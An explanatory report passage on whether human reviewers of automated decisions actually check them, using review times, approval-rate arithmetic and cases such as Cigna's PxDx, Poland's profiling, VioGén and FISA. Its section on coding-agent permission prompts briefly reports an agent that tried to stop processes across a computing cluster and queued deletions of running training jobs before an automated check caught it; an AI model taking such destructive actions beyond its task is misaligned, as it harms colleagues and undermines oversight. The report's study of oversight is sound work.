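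Review logs have the same problem. An override usually takes longer than an approval because the reviewer has to give a reason, as Utah judges do when they deny a warrant. Finding most of the overrides among the long reviews therefore does not show that slow reviewers catch more errors. The method used for the colonoscopies would work here too. An analyst would calculate each reviewer's typical time from approvals only and compare it with the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches.

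The best evidence that haste causes misses comes from trials that randomly assigned colonoscopy patients to a shorter or longer withdrawal of the scope. In one trial, summarised in NEJM Clinician, four highly skilled doctors examined 200 patients, withdrawing the scope over either three or six minutes. Every patient then had a second, six-minute withdrawal to find adenomas missed the first time. The calculated miss rate for adenomas was 48% after three minutes and 23% after six.

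A larger trial, *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020), used a timer to pace withdrawals in 1,027 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 36.6% of the nine-minute group and 27.1% of the six-minute group. Less experienced doctors improved most, from 23.5% at six minutes to 36.8% at nine. The Hospitalist reports another randomised trial in China that found fewer missed adenomas at nine minutes than at six. These gains are hard to reconcile with the observational data, where the benefit levelled off after seven minutes. The point at which extra time stops helping may depend on the doctor.

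Telling doctors to take longer has had mixed results. In *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008), a hospital asked all 42 of its endoscopists to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the scope. The share of examinations that met the target rose from 65% to almost 100%, but over 23,910 colonoscopies the number of polyps found per examination did not increase. *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008) found that the share of patients with a detected growth rose from 23.5% to 34.7% after doctors adopted an eight-minute minimum. The doctors also began using dedicated inspection techniques at the same time, so the extra minutes may not explain the whole increase, and the study had no comparison group.

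One possible reason for the difference is that a doctor can meet a seven-minute target without looking more carefully. A timer that paces the withdrawal, or a technique for inspecting the bowel, is more likely to change what the doctor does with the time. If an employer sets a minimum review time, recorded times will probably rise whether or not reviewers catch more errors.

### Answers too fast to be attempts

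The medical studies mostly compare slower and faster attempts at a task. Research on computer-based tests also covers rapid guessing, where test-takers click an answer without working on the question. This is closer to rubber-stamping than a hurried attempt is.

When some people guess at a question and others try to solve it, a chart of the answer times can have a narrow hump in the first few seconds and a broad one later. As *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* explains, analysts place a threshold between the humps and classify quicker answers as rapid responses. They can find the threshold by eye if there are only a few questions, but with many they often use a fixed threshold of about three seconds, or one that varies with the question. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* set each threshold at a tenth of the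 average answer time. The median threshold for 5,109 test-takers was 3.0 seconds, and the range was 1.8 to 5.2.

Accuracy can help check whether a time threshold picks out guesses. On a question with four options, guessers should be right about a quarter of the time, so answers faster than a good threshold should be too. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects can be explained by a diffusion/fast-guess mixture model* reanalyses a laboratory experiment in which participants judged the orientation of a striped patch under varying pressure to be quick. When the pressure was high, some people's response times had two peaks, and answers given in under 300 milliseconds were no more accurate than chance.

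Real tests don't always split so cleanly. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* examined 11 questions and found a possible threshold for only two of them. One test-taker fell below it on one question, and eight did on the other. On most of the questions, even very quick answers were right fairly often, so those test-takers were probably not guessing. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* reports that automated methods can also fail to find two humps, and that a method that relies on accuracy has trouble when guessers and solvers are about equally accurate.

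This last difficulty is much worse in a review queue. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is 95% accurate. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and never overrides a correct output is 99% accurate. That four-point gap is hard to detect in a small sample. The gap is 80 points among the wrong outputs alone, so analysts should compare reviewers on those outputs if they can identify them.

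A chart of review times can also show two humps even if the reviewer examines every case properly, because the queue may mix applicants who lack a required licence with applicants who need a full assessment. The analyst should draw a separate chart for each type of case. Thresholds based on the mean are also risky. In the Utah data, a tenth of the mean is well over two minutes with the 17 longest reviews included and 54 seconds without them.

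### Accepting wrong advice in a hurry

A person reviewing an automated decision can see the system's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure changes the way people use such answers. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires.

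In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of the line after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened equally often with and without the countdown (19 of 280 estimates each). Among cases where the expert had been right alone and the AI was wrong, the rate must have been higher, because the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right.

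The countdown increased the experts' reliance on the AI from an average of 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully). When the AI had misled them, their estimates were 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 without it. Each figure is based on 19 widely scattered estimates, so the difference could be due to chance. Across all the images, the AI's help reduced the experts' average error under time pressure from 15.3 points to 12.2. Relying on the system helps when it is mostly right, but reviewers are there to catch the cases in which it is wrong.

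Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help improved their accuracy most when they had the least time. But when the system was wrong, their assisted accuracy fell at all three viewing times, even at ten seconds, which is longer than the five or six seconds people usually take over this task when nobody hurries them.

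Longer reviews may even come with more deference to the AI. In the *Raising the Stakes* (2025) experiment, participants facing higher stakes deliberated longer, yet tended to rely more on the AI when it was wrong. A long logged review may therefore come from someone who thought hard and still deferred.

Experts are less likely than novices to follow wrong advice, but many still do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on tutoring decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A fast review may therefore deserve more trust when it comes from an expert than from a novice.

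### From scans and exams to case files

The general finding from the trials, that people miss things when their time is cut well below what a task needs, is the most likely to carry over to administrative review. The effect sizes and thresholds don't carry over. A radiologist searches an image for something that could be anywhere, while a caseworker checks an output against documents in which perhaps one page matters. Six minutes for a colonoscopy doesn't tell us how long a benefit file needs, and the three-second rule for test questions wouldn't flag a reviewer who spends ten seconds on a file that takes five minutes to read.

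Time limits can reduce accuracy on written cases too. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors' accuracy on obstetrics and gynaecology scenarios fell from 73.2% without a time limit to 49.6% with one. However, the trainees were solving the cases themselves, not reviewing a proposed answer.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a task much closer to office work. Participants in four workshops had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises, each with 41 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. The researchers studied how people approached the task and did not measure how many grading errors they caught. Many participants tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

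Under a tight time limit, skipping some files to examine others may well catch more errors than glancing at all of them. The log would then show one cluster of near-zero times and another of long ones, much like the two humps in test response times when some answers are rapid guesses. The reviewer's choice would be reasonable, but the people whose files were skipped would still have had a review in name only.

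The experiments also differ from real queues in ways that probably make reviewers look better than they would be at work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases, which a countdown on single images may not reproduce. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that scarce time and productivity targets in public offices lead people to accept decisions routinely instead of scrutinizing them, and that people get worse at detecting errors as they adapt. This is an opinion article, though it draws on Spatola's own experiments. A single short session could not show such a gradual decline. Errors are also far more common in the laboratory, which gives people more reason to stay alert. The AI was wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms, and half of the student radiographers' X-rays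 were abnormal.

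## What does an approval rate near 100% show?

Outside the laboratory, a tool may be wrong only once in a hundred cases. A reviewer who checks every file carefully will then approve about 99% of its outputs, only about one percentage point fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without checking.

### The arithmetic of approval

A reviewer may override an output because it is wrong and the reviewer notices, or may override a correct output by mistake. The approval rate is what remains after subtracting both kinds of override:

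approval rate = 1 − [e·s + (1 − e)·f]

Here e is the system error rate, the share of outputs sent to review that are wrong. The catch rate, s, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, so correct overrides make up e·s of all outputs sent to review. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides, which adds (1 − e)·f to the overall override rate.

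Suppose two benefit offices each review 1,000 outputs. The north office has an accurate tool and attentive reviewers, while the south office has a poor tool and reviewers who catch one error in ten.

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| System error rate (e) | 1% | 10% |
| Catch rate (s) | 90% | 10% |
| False override rate (f) | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 9 | 10 |
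| Correct outputs overridden | about 2 | about 1 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 1 | 90 |
| Approval rate | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The approval rates are the same, but the south office lets through 90 times as many errors. About one in 11 of the outputs it approves is wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 in the north.

A manager who sees only the approval rates can't tell which office has the problem. Someone has to measure the system error rate independently, for example by asking specialists to decide a random sample of the cases again without seeing the tool's output. Once we know e, the approval rate becomes much more useful. Correct overrides can't outnumber all overrides, so e·s can't be larger than the override rate, and therefore:

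s ≤ override rate ÷ e

In the south office, the override rate is 1.09% and the error rate is 10%, so the reviewers can't be catching more than about 11% of the errors, whatever the value of f. The same calculation sets no limit on the catch rate in the north office, because the error rate there is lower than the override rate.

The estimate of e must not come from the reviewers' own overrides. An employer might argue that its tool is 99% accurate because managers override only 1% of its outputs. This argument assumes that the managers catch the tool's errors, which is the point in dispute.

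The catch rate in the formula also applies only to errors the system really makes, which may be unusually hard to spot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) discusses this problem for AI-written software, where the builder and the checker tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 means the builder and checker fail independently, and a higher ratio means they share blind spots. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

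Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of planted errors but misses the system's own errors at twice that rate, or 40%. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the reviewer would approve 20 of them, compared with the 10 we would expect from the planted-error rate.

### How long does a run of approvals have to be?

A reviewer who has never overridden a decision may have the same true override rate as one who approves 98.9%, because a run of approvals can happen by chance. By the rule of three, a quick approximation, if something has not happened in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 approvals in a row, the reviewer's true override rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%.

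The rule is based on the probability of a run without overrides occurring by chance. A reviewer with a true override rate of 1% has a 99% chance of approving any one output, and a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of approving 300 in a row. An auditor who screens 40 such reviewers should expect about two to have no overrides after 300 cases, and would be wrong to single those two out. To rule out a true override rate of 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 cases without an override.

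Much shorter runs of approvals can be informative if we know how many overrides to expect. Suppose a recheck finds that 5% of outputs are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors would override at least 4% of outputs. The chance that this reviewer approves 74 outputs in a row is below 5%, and for 300 in a row it is about one in 200,000. An auditor who sees 300 approvals in a row can be confident that the reviewer is catching far fewer than 80% of the errors.

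This calculation assumes that the reviewer's cases are independent and contain errors at the same rate as the sample. If a team leader gives a trainee only the simplest files, the trainee could approve a long run of them because they contain no errors.

### An average can hide the people nobody reviewed

An approval rate for a whole queue can hide differences in how carefully reviewers check cases. In recruitment, the ICO found that managers considered high scorers but approved the rejections of low scorers with little scrutiny. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

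Suppose a tool marks 200 applicants green and 800 red. The manager reads the greens' answers and turns down 40 of them against the tool's advice, then rejects all 800 reds after a glance at each. The manager has agreed with the tool on 960 of 1,000 applicants, an approval rate of 96%. Split by colour, the rate is 80% for the greens and 100% for the reds. Because the manager scrutinised only the greens, the review could add rejections but could not help anyone the tool had undervalued.

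The overall approval rate also changes with the mix of cases. If the next vacancy attracts 500 greens and 500 reds and the manager behaves the same way, the overrides rise to 100 and the approval rate falls to 90%. The reds are still getting no review, but an employer tracking the rate might think a recent training course had made the manager more critical.

Splitting the approval rate by the output's effect on the person, such as whether it grants or refuses something, would expose this pattern. Splitting it by score band, type of case or reviewer can expose others. But each split leaves fewer cases in each group. If a vacancy has only 30 ambers and the manager overrides none of them, then by the rule of three, the true override rate could still be as high as about 10%.

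An approval rate can leave out rejections made without human review. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals in the UK, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. An employer that does this could report an approval rate based only on the candidates who reached a manager.

Under the ICO's approach, employers that give only some candidates a good review must either extend that review to every candidate or apply the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions. They can't rely on the work managers or psychologists did when setting up the tool, because it took place long before any decision about a particular applicant.

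### The defence that weak cases were fixed first

The best defence of a high approval rate is that people fix or withdraw weak cases before anyone counts them. Walton (2013) made this argument as presiding judge of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for surveillance in foreign intelligence investigations. Press reports had repeatedly cited the court's approval rate of over 99%, and he explained in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the figure covered only final applications.

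The government normally has to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it, often calls the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The staff then tell the government the judge's preliminary view, and the government can add information, amend the request, ask for a hearing, submit the application unchanged or drop it. If it drops a request because the judge seems likely to refuse, the published statistics show no refusal.

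In July 2013, Walton could say only that the court sought more information or changed the terms in "a significant percentage of cases". The court had just begun to count them. In October, Walton reported that the court's inquiry or action had led to substantive changes to the government's information or to the authority granted in 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September, not counting corrections of typing errors.

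If we count each of those changes as an override, the court's override rate rises from under 1% to about 24%. The rate also depends on the stage at which it is measured in Utah, where judges approved 93% of warrant applications at first submission and 98% eventually.

The 24.4% figure is good evidence that the court was not simply signing applications, but weaker evidence of how demanding it was, because an application that gained a missing fact counts the same as one from which the judge removed a surveillance power. Walton conceded that the exchanges were mostly informal, and that it could be a judgment call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. He did not say how many applications the government dropped. The count also covers only three months, during which senators were asking about the court's practices, although Walton believed the period was typical.

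Walton also pointed out that judges approve ordinary criminal wiretaps even more often. From 2008 to 2012, they declined to authorise only five of 13,593 applications, an approval rate of 99.96%. But he described a very similar process for those wiretaps, in which applicants submit a proposed application before the final one, so the comparison doesn't show whether both sets of judges were careful or neither was.

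An organisation that uses this defence for its own reviewers needs records of the earlier stage. For instance, a benefits agency might send every case in which its software has low confidence to a specialist team. Its ordinary reviewers would then have a high approval rate for a good reason, because they would see only straightforward cases. The agency should be able to show how many cases it diverted and what the specialists did with them.

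### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

In Poland, staff sometimes influenced cases before approvals were counted, in ways the software did not record. The system used 24 questions to sort job seekers into three profiles. The software answered eight from existing records. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and chose each answer from a set list. A formula then assigned a profile, which determined the help the person could apply for. The counsellor could change the profile but had to type a justification.

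Counsellors accepted nearly all profiles. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites ministry figures that counsellors changed 0.58% of them, and *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) cites later research that put corrections below 4%.

Although counsellors approved 99.4% of outputs, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. A minister defending the system and a critic of it could therefore each cite an accurate figure. The share of reviewers who have ever disagreed is a poor substitute for the share of outputs they reject, because it includes reviewers who have made only one override in their whole career.

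Agreeing with the computer was also much easier than disagreeing. Counsellors who disagreed had to take time to write a justification, which the ministry could check. When a counsellor started to change a profile, the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

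Staff approved about 99% of the system's outputs, but that doesn't show they supported it. In an official evaluation described by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said that the system should change.

Some counsellors used their judgment earlier, when entering the answers. One question was why the person found it difficult to take up work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if she thought the main problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automated score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur confirm that caseworkers sometimes influenced the result through the data they entered.

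A counsellor who picks answers to get the profile she wants will then approve it, and the log will record that she agreed with the computer. A low override rate can therefore occur alongside a lot of such human influence, which is not necessarily good. The job seeker could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and could not appeal the profile. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took four minutes or less, which leaves at most about 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

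A wrong profile is also hard to define. The law called for help that suited each person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15. Nobody had tested the profiles against people's needs or their chances of finding work. Without an agreed standard for a correct profile, we can't calculate the system's error rate or how many errors the counsellors missed.

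Poland withdrew the system in 2019 because of a 2018 Constitutional Tribunal ruling, not because of the override rate. The Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified by statute the types of data used for profiling, instead of leaving them to a ministerial regulation.

### Spain's VioGén

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer completes a questionnaire, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the police provide. Officers keep the software's score in 95% of cases, according to a figure that critics often quote.

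The figure predates the version of the questionnaire that the police adopted in 2019. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which the auditing organisation Eticas carried out without access to the ministry's data, also took it from 2014 research. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, attributes it to the Eticas audit, so a reader could easily take it for a recent measurement.

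In one place, Eticas restates the figure as 95% of officers choosing not to alter the score. That is a different quantity, and Poland's numbers show how much the two can differ.

VioGén's rules allowed officers to raise a score but not lower it. An officer who believed a score was too high had to leave it, and the record would show an approval. To apply the approval formula to VioGén, we would have to count only the scores that were too low as correctable errors. Officers could have raised the score in nearly every case, since 87% of active cases in 2021 were in the two lowest levels.

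Some evidence suggests that low scores could be dangerously wrong. Sanz Gallardo cites an analysis of New York Times data in which 55 of 247 women killed after a police assessment (22%) had been rated at low or negligible risk. This percentage is not the system's error rate, because it covers only women who were killed. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of women with low ratings who were not attacked again and the number who were attacked but survived. The 22% also doesn't show how carefully officers considered the 55 ratings.

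Spain announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025, after officials faced questions about whether it worked (*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, The New York Times, 2025). The new version, VioGén 2, no longer has a "no risk" category. According to Sanz Gallardo, officers must now also collect information about the woman's circumstances, and the police draw up personalised protection plans. Sanz Gallardo's article still uses the 95% figure to describe how officers behave, but that figure comes from a 2014 study, so it can't show whether they question the reformed system more often.

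### Approving an AI agent's commands

Software developers now review automated proposals many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a figure of 97%. Anthropic used the high rate to argue for replacing most of the prompts with an automated check.

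Anthropic suggests that many users click through the prompts by reflex. It also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which users would be right to approve. The 97% approval rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Users were far more critical of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts, and rejected 39% of them. This suggests that people who approve almost every command can still say no. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. A plan is also easier to judge than a single command in the middle of a long task.

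To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

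Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers may have been less careful because they were not risking their own projects. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is very low, and the decline during a session is what we would expect if repeated prompts wear down attention.

The overall approval rate would barely change even if users caught every dangerous prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, so that 100,000 prompts include 100 dangerous ones. Users who catch 13.6% of these would reject about 14. If they caught all 100, they would reject 86 more prompts, and the approval rate would fall from 97% to about 96.9%. When errors are this rare, nearly all rejections happen for other reasons.

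The 97% also excludes approvals that users gave in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users run about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval and experienced users give the agent more freedom. The people most willing to approve everything may therefore account for few of the prompts in the calculation.

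A developer who approves a command without reading it is in a different position from an official who approves a refusal without reading it. The developer asked for the task, knows roughly what it should involve, and will often have to repair any damage, so deciding that checking every command isn't worth the time can be a reasonable choice about their own risk. The official is deciding about a stranger who did not choose the tool, can't see the screen, and will suffer the consequences of a mistake, and nobody has given the official permission to take that risk on the stranger's behalf.

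Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who use agents have to pursue their own goal while supervising the system. An official has no comparable personal task, although a backlog can create similar pressure.

The distinction no longer holds when an agent can affect other people. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A developer who approved such commands would be deciding for colleagues who knew nothing about them, and would have a duty to those colleagues to check the commands carefully first.

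### When reviewers override almost everything

Like a high approval rate, a high override rate can be a sign that reviewers aren't considering each case carefully. Hospital prescribing software, for example, warns doctors about possible problems with an order, such as an interaction between two drugs. Doctors dismiss some kinds of alert almost every time, often within seconds, and each dismissal counts as an override.

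A quick dismissal can be correct. The doctor may already know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or may have seen the same irrelevant warning ten times that week. But a doctor who has learned that most alerts don't matter may also dismiss an important one without reading it.

Suppose the software produces 1,000 alerts at each of two hospitals, of which 900 are irrelevant and 100 are important. Doctors at the first hospital read the alerts and dismiss 890 of the irrelevant ones and, by mistake, 10 of the important ones. Doctors at the second hospital dismiss 90% of alerts out of habit, regardless of content, including 810 irrelevant ones and 90 important ones. Both hospitals have an override rate of 90%, but the second dismisses nine times as many important alerts.

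The doctors who read the alerts override 98.9% of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and 10% of the correct ones (the false override rate). The doctors who act out of habit override 90% of both, so their decisions are unrelated to whether the alert was right. The same is true of a caseworker who approves 99% of outputs and overrides the other 1% at random. That caseworker's catch rate and false override rate are both 1%.

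## What do high volume and concentrated workload show?

An analyst needs timestamps to compare review times with a reading-time floor, and outsiders often can't get them. The number of cases a reviewer decided is usually easier to find. From that number alone, an analyst can put an upper limit on how much attention each case received.

### The capacity calculation

The calculation divides the reviewer's working time by the number of cases:

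most time per case, on average = available working time ÷ cases decided

A caseworker who decides 400 benefit cases in a 160-hour month has at most 24 minutes for each on average. Meetings, training and emails reduce that time, so the calculation errs in the reviewer's favour.

The limit applies only to the average time per case. A reviewer who averaged ten seconds per case could have ignored most of the files and studied a few properly. The calculation also has to include any overtime the reviewer worked and any time colleagues spent preparing the files, both of which raise the limit.

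The calculation also works in reverse. If an organisation believes a proper review takes five minutes, it can multiply that by the number of cases to find how many hours of reviewing it has to pay for.

### Cigna's PxDx system

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to review claims for certain tests and treatments. The investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, saw internal records showing that one medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, denied roughly 60,000 of them in one month of 2022. A month of 160 working hours has 576,000 seconds, so the director had at most 9.6 seconds per denial, even with no other duties. Working every hour of a 30-day month would still have allowed only 43 seconds per denial.

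PxDx uses a list that pairs procedures with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers them medically necessary. When a doctor bills for a procedure on the list, software compares the procedure code with the patient's diagnosis code. Cigna pays automatically if they match and sends the claim to a medical director for denial if they don't. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said, which is a fifth of a second per claim.

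Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica. ProPublica took the figures from spreadsheets Cigna used to track how fast the doctors worked. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, and the director with 60,000 denials in a month would have finished them in 20 hours. The capacity calculation gave a higher limit of 9.6 seconds per denial because it assumed that the director did nothing else all month, but even that is too short to read a medical file.

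Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that paying a claim for a cheap procedure used to cost Cigna less than reviewing it. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse and then a medical director had to review the claim. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It had been paying for the test without review. It estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. The estimated savings were about $135 per denied claim, so a conventional review could have cost more than it saved.

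According to Cigna (2023), PxDx is instead meant to speed up payments to doctors for common, low-cost procedures. Cigna says the software uses no artificial intelligence and covers about 50 procedures, and that no patient goes without care because of the review, which takes place after treatment. In its longer account of the process, Cigna adds that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, and that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. But Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims. When Cigna later asked a court to dismiss one of the lawsuits over the system, it relied on another of Muney's statements, that PxDx identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

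The 94% figure doesn't show whether the directors reviewed anything, because the automatic payments never needed a director. Cigna's better argument is that the check is simple. Comparing two codes does take about a second, but the software had already done that. A director could add something only by opening the file to look for what the codes didn't include, such as a clerical error or an unusual reason for the test.

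A code comparison can miss that a test was justified, as one patient's claim shows. Nick van Terheyden had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. We can't work out how often the denials were wrong from a single case, or from appeals, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, according to a document ProPublica saw.

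Spending five minutes on each of the 60,000 claims would have taken 5,000 hours, the work of about 31 full-time directors. Muney said that manual review would be inefficient and require hiring many more medical directors.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top reviewer's share of all decisions. It ignores how the remaining cases are divided, so analysts can add the effective number of approvers:

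effective number of approvers = 1 ÷ (sum of each reviewer's share, squared)

If ten reviewers each decide a tenth of the cases, the squares of their shares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is 10. If one reviewer instead decides 55% and the other nine decide 5% each, the sum is 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325, and the effective number is 1 ÷ 0.325, or about 3.1. The decisions are then about as concentrated as if three reviewers shared them equally.

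ProPublica gives two-month totals for three of Cigna's medical directors. If those totals cover the same two months as the overall figure of 300,000, we can estimate both measures.

| Medical director | PxDx denials in two months | Share of 300,000 | Most time per denial in 320 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 121,000 | 40% | 9.5 seconds |
| Second | more than 80,000 | 27% | 14.4 seconds |
| Third | more than 63,000 | 21% | 18.3 seconds |
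| All others | about 36,000 | 12% | unknown |

The effective number of approvers is between 3.4 and 3.6, however the other directors divided the remaining 12%.

Concentration is most useful for finding the reviewers whose capacity an auditor should calculate first, because an office-wide average would hide them. It is not on its own a sign of formal-only review. An office whose only reviewer decides 20 cases a month has an effective number of 1, but that reviewer can spend eight hours on each case. If ten reviewers each decide 20,000 cases a month, the effective number is 10, yet none of them has time to read the cases.

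### Bursts of decisions

A monthly total also doesn't show whether a reviewer rushed some decisions. The caseworker with 400 cases a month had an average of 24 minutes for each, but might have decided 200 of them in four hours on the last afternoon, at 72 seconds per case. An analyst can detect such bursts by finding the largest number of decisions a reviewer made in any period of a fixed length, such as 15 minutes.

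In March 2020, the Louisville judge Mary Shaw signed five related warrants within 12 minutes, according to Louisville Public Media's *Judge who signed Breonna Taylor search warrant facing rare competition* (2022). All five were no-knock warrants (Inside Edition's *Breonna Taylor Case*). One was for Breonna Taylor's apartment, where officers killed her during the raid.

Shaw approved the five warrants in 12 minutes, an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds each. If the 12 minutes ran from the first signature to the last, they exclude the time spent on the first application, and the average for the other four is three minutes. Both figures are close to Utah's median approval time of 2 minutes 50 seconds, so the pace was not unusually fast for ordinary warrant review, although a no-knock raid is more dangerous than most searches. The five applications also came from one investigation and may have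 repeated much of the same text.

A slower review might not have prevented the raid. The detective who wrote the affidavit claimed to have verified through a postal inspector that a suspected drug dealer was receiving packages at Taylor's home, but a postal inspector later denied it (National Criminal Justice Association). Rereading the affidavit wouldn't have exposed the claim as false, though a judge who asked about it might have learned more. Another officer, who pleaded guilty to a federal charge over the warrant, said the detective took the application to Shaw because he believed she would not scrutinise it closely (Louisville Public Media). A fellow judge, Charles Cunningham, wrote that Shaw had "methodically applied the law" to the facts she received (Louisville Public Media, *Judge On Search Warrant Task Force Disciplined For Public Opinions*, 2021). We can't tell from the timing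 of the signatures which of them was right about how Shaw reviewed the warrants.

### Why one name can appear on so many cases

If an office randomly assigns 1,000 cases among ten reviewers, each will almost always get between 70 and 130. A reviewer with 550 did not get them by chance, but there may be an innocent reason.

Some reviewers handle more cases because they are on duty when the cases arrive. In Louisville, one judge was on call at any hour to consider warrants, according to *Search Warrants Under Scrutiny As Police Killings Spark Reforms* (Ryan, 2020). An analyst can test this explanation against the rota. If it is right, a judge who covers 40% of the night shifts should have about 40% of the night-time warrants.

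The rota would not fully explain the concentration of work in Louisville, because officers could take a request to any of 30 judges, not just the one on call. Cunningham said, in effect, that some judges make time for warrants while others dodge them, so the most obliging judge would end up with the most work. But the same concentration would appear if police sought out a lenient judge. The courts kept no record of refused requests, so nobody could check whether officers then took them to another judge. Even counting each judge's approvals was difficult, because many signatures were illegible until the judges began using name stamps (Louisville Public Media).

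Organisations also send difficult or unusual cases to specialists. A fraud expert may decide nearly all the suspected fraud cases in an insurance office and few of the others. Calculating each reviewer's share of decisions separately for each type of case would show this specialisation.

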